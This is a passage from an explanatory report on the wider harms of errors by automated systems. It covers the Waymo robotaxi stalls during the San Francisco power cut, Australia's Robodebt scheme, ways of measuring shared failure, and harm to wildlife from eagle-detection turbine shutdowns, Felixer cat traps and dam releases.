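Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company classed as needing outside help. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars. Its figure of "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled must be a count of stops, since there were only 829 cars. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The city thinks its own count is too low, because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. It also cannot fully separate the effect of the cars from the effect of the power cut.

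Waiting was a sensible fallback for a single car, as it would have been for the Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian. But when many cars waited at once, they blocked fire engines and buses. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some of Waymo's cars also blocked one another, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the remote system treats every car as independent. A safety test of a single car at a dark junction would probably have missed these problems.

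### What changed afterwards

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there need fewer confirmations. This reduces the delay but makes the cars somewhat less cautious, so Waymo will have to watch for collisions at dark junctions.

California approved broader rules in April 2026, some of which take effect in stages. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer emergency workers within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. The state can limit fleet size when public safety requires it. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former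 adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for backup remote staff in case of a catastrophic failure.

Later stoppages had different causes. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026), and Gioino (2026) reports that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours. In July, Waymo's cars ran out of charge during a busy holiday period in San Francisco and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026). An operator cannot foresee every such cause, so cities also need a plan for clearing a stopped fleet.

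### Robodebt

People in the same situation should get the same decision from a public agency, but when that decision is wrong, consistency repeats the error for all of them. This happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019.

The scheme was meant to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office mostly had annual figures. Software compared welfare records with tax records and sent people requests to explain any difference. If someone did not supply payslips, which could be several years old, the software divided their annual income evenly over the period of employment in the tax record, often the full 26 fortnights.

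Suppose a waiter earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, lost his job, and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. If his employer's record covered the whole year, the calculation assigned him an income of 1,000 dollars for every fortnight, including those in which he had earned nothing. The government then demanded that he repay benefits he had been entitled to. Repeating the calculation would give the same answer. It worked for people with steady wages but failed for those with irregular work, who were more likely to need benefits.

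Robodebt did not depend on a learned model, although it is often cited as a failure of AI. The averaging was fixed arithmetic, and automation let the government apply it to far more cases. Staff had investigated about 20,000 such differences a year, while the automated scheme started about 20,000 cases a week at its peak. In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia put the debts wrongly claimed from about 433,000 people at no less than 1.76 billion Australian dollars.

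The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. The software correctly implemented a mistaken requirement, so better software testing would not have helped.

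The consistency did have one benefit. Once the government accepted that the method was unlawful, it could identify the debts based on averaging and refund them as a group. If people had made the same number of unrelated mistakes, the government would have had to reopen each case.

### Measuring shared failure

The error rate of a single decision would not have revealed the harm in any of these cases. Three other measures come closer.

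| Measure | What it counts | Current use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people failed by every provider | People whom all providers wrongly refuse, as a share of those who apply to all of them | Researchers estimate it for hiring, but from rejections, not known errors |
| Largest simultaneous outage | The most cars, customers or services out of action at one moment | California collects data on individual stops by driverless taxis, from which someone could calculate it |
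| Time to restore a service | Time from the first disruption until the service, or the street, works again | Electricity regulators have long used similar measures for power cuts |

Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks in the European Union, when they classify a computer failure, to consider how many clients it affects and how long it lasts. The law covers computer systems in general, so an AI failure that wrongly refuses people while the bank's service keeps running could fall outside it.

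The total number of stops is a poor measure of the largest outage, meaning the most cars stopped at once. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times over 11 hours. If the stops had been evenly spread and lasted five minutes each, about 12 cars would have been stopped at any moment. If half of the stops had come in a single hour and lasted 20 minutes each, an average of about 265 cars would have been stopped at any moment during that hour. San Francisco cannot tell which case is closer to what happened, because Waymo treats its detailed reports on stops as confidential.

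Restoration time depends on who is affected. Waymo's customers waited from 5:55 p.m., when the company suspended its rides, until the next day, when it resumed most of them. For an ambulance driver, the relevant time is how long the cars stayed in the road. The city received most of its reports about them between 6 and 8 p.m., after the rides had stopped.

The share of people whom every provider fails is the hardest to measure. Measuring it requires linking each person's applications across competing companies, which raises privacy problems, and finding out which refusals were mistakes. A regulator could avoid both difficulties by sending the same invented applications to every lender. It would know which applicants could repay, so it could count those whom every lender wrongly refused.

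## Harm to nature from AI errors

Limits on harm to wildlife are mostly based on the effect on the population, whereas limits on harm to people are usually based on the risk to each individual, because nobody should have to bear an intolerable risk for the benefit of others. A sparrow species with millions of members can easily survive the loss of one bird, but losing one breeding eagle matters a good deal where only a hundred pairs remain.

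American conservation law has a formula for this, written for whales, seals and other marine mammals. It estimates how many animals a population can lose to human causes in a year and still recover or stay healthy:

tolerable losses = minimum population × half the maximum growth rate × recovery factor.

The recovery factor ranges from 0.1 for endangered species to 1 for secure ones. Biologists have since applied the method to birds. For a hypothetical population of 1,000 eagles that can grow by at most 10 percent a year, it sets a limit of 50 deaths a year if the species is secure and 5 if it is endangered. These limits cover deaths from all human causes. If power lines and cars already kill four of the endangered eagles a year, errors by all the AI systems in the area can kill at most one more a year without exceeding the limit.

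How long the harm continues matters as well as how many animals it affects. Suppose the fish below the invented reservoir live for six years and spawn every autumn from the age of three. A surge that washes away one year's eggs leaves a gap in one age group, but the adults spawn again the next year. If surges wash away the eggs six years in a row, no young fish replace the adults and the population dies out. Restocking might reverse the loss, unless these were the last fish of their kind.

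The EU's draft guidance on serious incidents uses similar criteria. Because the AI Act does not define serious harm to the environment, the European Commission refers to two directives. The Environmental Liability Directive (2004/35/EC) covers damage to protected species and habitats, water and land. The Environmental Crime Directive ((EU) 2024/1203) singles out irreversible or long-lasting, widespread damage to significant ecosystems, protected habitats, air, soil or water. The draft lists four things to consider: the environment's prior condition, how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether it is reversible.

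It attaches no numbers to them. A provider would need to know how many fish lived in the river before an accident, and few software companies will know that. Some systems may also fall outside the duty to report. The Digital Omnibus describes a safety function as one that prevents or reduces risks to people or property, so a camera system that protects only eagles may not count as high-risk, even if its errors kill many of them.

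### Stopping wind turbines for eagles

Wind turbine blades kill eagles, and some operators use camera systems to stop a turbine when an eagle approaches. One such system, IdentiFlight, detects moving objects with wide-angle cameras. A stereo camera then turns towards each object, estimates its distance and photographs it ten times a second, and software classifies the object as an eagle or something else.

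McClure, Rolek and colleagues (2021), in *Eagles enter rotor‐swept zones of wind turbines at rates that vary*, describe the stopping rule at Top of the World, a wind farm in Wyoming. The software had to identify a bird as an eagle with at least 90 percent confidence before stopping a turbine. For most of the study, it then stopped any turbine within 150 metres of the bird. It stopped turbines between 150 and 350 metres away only if the eagle's path would reach the blades within ten seconds.

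An AI system that stops wind turbines to protect eagles can do well at one part of its job and badly at another. In *Effectiveness of an artificial intelligence-based system to curtail wind turbines*, Duerr, Parsons and colleagues (2023) measured how well one such system recognised eagles, avoided false alarms and saved electricity, but not whether it prevented deaths. During the year-long test at the Manzana wind farm in California, the turbines kept turning while the system logged the stops it would have triggered. Biologists identified the birds in the photographs without seeing the software's classifications.

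The system correctly classified 77 percent of the records that showed eagles and 85 percent of the rest. It makes about one record a second, so it may miss an eagle in one record and recognise it in the next. The manufacturer changed the software several times during the year, and the results varied widely.

| Software | Correct overall | Eagle records missed | Other records mistaken for eagles |
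|---|---|---|---|
| Original, based on features such as size and colour | 85% | 9% | 15% |
| First neural network | 94% | 31% | 4% |
| Upgraded neural network | 84% | 10% | 16% |

The first neural network was clearly the most accurate, although it missed more than three times as large a share of the eagle records as the original did. Its developers had concentrated on the ravens that the software kept mistaking for eagles. Other records outnumbered eagle records by about 13 to 1, so reducing mistakes with ravens raised the accuracy even as mistakes with eagles became more common.

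The abundance of ravens also explains the false alarms. Over the year, the system triggered 850 stops for eagles and 5,439 for other things, mostly ravens. Although it misclassified only 15 percent of non-eagle records, it triggered about six mistaken stops for every correct one.

These mistakes would have wasted little electricity. The average stop lasted less than four minutes, and the stops totaled 355 hours, or about 0.2 percent of the combined hours in a year for the 21 turbines involved. At full power, 1.5 megawatts each, the turbines would have lost about 530 megawatt-hours, worth 21,000 dollars at an assumed price of 40 dollars per megawatt-hour. Stopping and restarting also wears out the machinery, but Duerr and colleagues did not measure this wear.

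Even a correctly recognised eagle may be in no danger. At Top of the World, about 30 percent of the eagle flights that came within 150 metres of a turbine then entered the space its blades sweep. The average for individual turbines ranged from 19 to 45 percent, so McClure and colleagues suggest operators could adjust the stopping rule for each turbine and season.

A correct shutdown order can also come too late. Turbines at Manzana take a minute to stop on average. An eagle gliding at 15 metres a second covers 900 metres in that time, and the cameras can classify birds only up to 1,000 metres away. Turbines at the Wyoming site need at least 20 seconds to stop, so an eagle flying straight at one could have triggered the ten-second rule and reached the blades while they were still turning.

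### Did fewer eagles die?

To find out, someone has to count carcasses. McClure, Rolek and colleagues (2021), in *Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines*, compared Top of the World with a wind farm 15 kilometres away that did not have the system. After correcting for carcasses that searchers miss, they estimated that deaths fell by 63 percent at Top of the World and rose by 113 percent at the other site. If deaths at Top of the World would otherwise have risen by the same proportion, then

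deaths with the cameras / deaths expected without them = 0.37 / 2.13 ≈ 0.17.

They reported a reduction of 82 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 75 to 89 percent.

Huso and Dalthorp (2023), in *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate*, dispute the size and precision of this result. They object that nobody knows whether deaths at Top of the World would have followed those at its neighbour. The study also compared a four-year average with a single later year, although deaths vary from year to year. They add that the change at the neighbouring site depends heavily on an arbitrary date dividing "before" from "after", and that 7 of 42 reported deaths are missing from the data. They estimate a 50 percent reduction, with an interval from an 89 percent reduction to a 159 percent increase. They accept that stopping turbines could save eagles but do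 not think these data show that it did.

In their reply, *Reanalysis ignores pertinent data, includes inappropriate observations* (2023), McClure and colleagues say they chose the date in advance and left out the seven carcasses because people had found them by chance or outside the search areas. They also object that the reanalysis leaves out the neighbouring site, and report that with that site and the original date included, the reanalysis supports the cameras.

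By then they had published a revised analysis, *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment* (McClure, Rolek and colleagues, 2022). It compared identical turbines at both sites, left out the installation period and added data from 2020. Searchers had found the following numbers of dead eagles.

| Site | Four years before | About 16 months after |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the World, with cameras | 18 | 2 |
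| Neighbouring site, without cameras | 7 | 4 |

The revised estimate was an 85 percent reduction, with an interval of 12 to 100 percent. The raw counts give a similar reduction, 81 percent, because (2/18) / (4/7) is about 0.19. But if searchers had found four dead eagles at Top of the World and two at the other site in the later period, the reduction would have been only 22 percent.

The cameras probably saved eagles, since the revised analysis gives a 97 percent probability that the death rate fell relative to the neighbouring site. But the lower limit of the estimate dropped from 75 to 12 percent, so the critics were right that the original result was much too precise. The cameras were also not compared simply with no protection, because the operator had used human observers to decide when to stop turbines at Top of the World since 2014. The cameras may therefore have done better than those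 observers.

Newer reports do not establish how many deaths such systems prevent. In July 2025, RenewEconomy's *Wind farm bird protection continues to cut eagle deaths* reported Goldwind Australia's claim that no eagles had died at its Cattle Hill wind farm in Tasmania, where an endangered eagle lives, for more than a year and a half, since an upgrade to IdentiFlight. The company also said that stopping turbines reduced output at two wind farms by about 1 percent. By the rule for tests without a failure, a year and a half without a death rules out only a rate above two deaths a year, and only if searchers find every carcass.

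C3 News Mag describes trials of DTBird, a system that uses sounds to drive birds away, at two American wind farms between 2017 and 2024. The system reduced the number of eagles entering high-risk zones by 20 to 30 percent, but this does not show how many deaths it prevented. *Bird collisions with wind generators in China*, a recent review, notes that performance assessments of bird detection systems are scarce and sometimes proprietary.

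### Poisoning the right animal

When a turbine stops for a raven, the operator loses a few minutes of electricity, but a mistake by the Felixer, an Australian device for controlling feral cats, can poison a protected animal. The device stands beside a track and squirts poisonous gel onto the fur of a passing cat, which swallows the poison as it grooms itself. Missing a cat also endangers wildlife, because feral cats have contributed to most of Australia's 30 or so mammal extinctions since European settlement.

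Felixer models 3.0 and 3.1 measure passing animals with lasers and apply fixed rules about their size, shape and speed, but model 3.2 has a camera and an AI classifier. *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024) describes a 30-month trial of all three models in the New South Wales desert.

The devices fired at 292 of 1,144 passing cats, one fox (also a target species) and 11 non-targets: nine kangaroos, a tumbleweed and a greater bilby (a threatened marsupial). Pedler and colleagues put the device's target specificity at 99.93 percent, but that figure includes thousands of vehicles and small rodents, which look very little like cats. For the bilby, the error rate was one in 164 passes.

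On a stricter setting, the laser models fired at fewer other animals but also at fewer cats. They fired at 20 to 23 percent of cats and 0.4 percent of kangaroos, compared with 40 to 43 percent and 2.3 percent on the standard setting. The AI model fired at 44 percent of cats and at nothing else, but it was available for only 601 nights. At their average rate, the laser models would have made about 1.4 mistakes in that many nights, with a one in four chance of making none, so the trial does not show that the AI model is safer.

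The danger depends on which animals live nearby. In an earlier trial in South Australia, the Felixer trap did not fire at any of 1,024 non-target objects, according to Scimex's *Felixer, the grooming trap, works to control feral cats*. By the rule for tests without a failure, its error rate there was below about 0.3 percent. Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*, then tested the laser version without poison, mostly in Tasmania. It classified 23 percent of 528 passes by Tasmanian devils as targets, because these endangered animals resemble cats in size, shape and gait. The South Australian trial could not have revealed this because no devils live there.

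A squirt would not always kill a devil. The dose that kills half of them is 4.2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A cartridge contains 8 milligrams, which is enough to reach that dose in a young devil of 1.9 kilograms, while an adult of 8 kilograms would have to swallow more than four cartridges. Rickards and colleagues recommend considering the season before using the device, to protect young devils, and testing the AI version on devils.

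The rarer the protected animal, the more certain the device should be before it fires. If *p* is the probability that the animal is a cat, firing is worthwhile only when

p × benefit of hitting a cat > (1 − p) × harm of hitting a protected animal.

If the harm is 100 times the benefit, *p* has to be above 99 percent, and if it is 1,000 times, above 99.9 percent. A cat that the device spares may walk past again the next night, but a small population may take years to replace a lost breeding devil. Turbines justify a lower threshold because, at the assumed price, a mistaken stop wastes less than four dollars of electricity. Requiring 90 percent confidence before stopping makes sense only if wear on the turbine is expensive.

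Rarity also makes the error rate harder to measure, because a rare animal seldom passes the device. The Tasmanian trial recorded only 25 passes by common wombats, and the device wrongly classified three of them as targets. Even if it had classified all 25 correctly, its true error rate for wombats could have been as high as 11 percent.

Felixers must kill cats as well as spare other animals. In the New South Wales trial, cameras detected cats less than half as often in the area with Felixers as in the area next to it. The trial had only one area of each kind, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap. At least 24 targeted cats survived, 18 of them because staff had loaded too few cartridges.

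### The fish below the dam

Suppose that after a storm the reservoir controller correctly forecasts dry weather. To save water, it cuts the release from 60 to 10 cubic metres per second within 20 minutes. Every gate moves as commanded and nobody is hurt, but the river falls by 40 centimetres. Young fish that were sheltering in the shallows are trapped in pools cut off from the river, where they die as the pools warm up or drain.

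Hydropower licences often prevent this with a ramping rate, a limit on how fast the operator may raise or lower the river. The limit for the invented dam might be

river level 60 minutes ago − river level now ≤ 5 centimetres,

measured at a gauge below the dam and checked every minute. Engineers can test the controller against this rule in a simulation, and inspectors can later check the gauge's records without knowing anything about the software. Checking only on the hour would be too weak, because the river could fall by 5 centimetres just before eleven o'clock and another 5 just after.

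When the malfunctioning controller shuts down, the gates move to a small opening, which is harmless to campers. But if the gates were wide open, closing them quickly can strand as many fish as a bad command would. The fallback therefore also has to close the gates gradually, unless a surge is threatening the campsite.

Slower closing uses more water. At 5 centimetres an hour, the river takes eight hours to fall by 40 centimetres. If the flow decreases evenly, the dam releases about 690,000 cubic metres more than it would with the 20-minute closure. The ramping rate therefore has to be a fixed constraint that the controller cannot relax to save water.

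Fish can still be stranded when the river falls no faster than the limit allows, because the safe rate depends on the species, the season and the slope of the banks. Biologists therefore need to search the exposed gravel after the river falls and consider how often it falls. If each drop strands and kills 1 percent of the remaining young fish, 30 drops in a season would kill 26 percent of them (1 − 0.99³⁰).

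### Animals missing from the statistics

Nobody can set a tolerable rate for a harm without counting how often it happens. In October 2025 a Waymo taxi killed KitKat, a cat that lived at a shop in San Francisco, and this became news because neighbours knew the cat. The death does not affect Waymo's comparison with human drivers, which counts crashes by outcomes such as injuries to people and airbag deployments. A self-driving car could therefore have an excellent safety record by this measure while killing more animals than a human driver would.

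Driverless cars could kill fewer animals than human drivers do, since their sensors work in the dark and they do not get tired. To find out, researchers would need to compare how many animals of each species driverless cars and human drivers hit per million miles on the same roads at the same hours. Human drivers seldom report hitting a small animal. Insurance claims include many collisions with deer, which damage cars, but hardly any with toads. Driverless cars record their journeys, so their operators could at least count the collisions that the sensors detect.

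A total count of animal deaths would not be enough to show the harm to each species. Only about 200 Florida panthers remain in the wild, and cars are among their main causes of death. One extra panther death a year would matter far more to the species than a thousand extra pigeon deaths would to pigeons.

### Errors and resource use

AI harms nature even when it makes no mistakes. Data centres use electricity and water, and making their chips takes energy and mined materials. Two AI systems that run the same amount of computation on the same equipment have the same footprint, even if one makes far more errors. A reliability score therefore cannot measure this harm, and the use of energy, water and materials needs to be measured separately.

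Some ways of making AI more reliable increase its environmental footprint. Sampling a language model repeatedly at each step until one answer leads by three votes at least triples the computation. Running three forecasting models of equal size instead of one has a similar effect. The extra electricity is justified to prevent a flood at a dam whose gates move three times a day, but it may not be for a service that answers millions of trivial questions a day.

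An error can also increase resource use elsewhere. If the turbines at Manzana would otherwise have been running at full power, the mistaken stops reduced wind generation by about 450 megawatt-hours. Replacing that electricity with output from a gas power station emitting 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour would have produced about 180 tonnes of emissions. Those emissions count as harm from errors because a system that could tell ravens from eagles would have avoided them.
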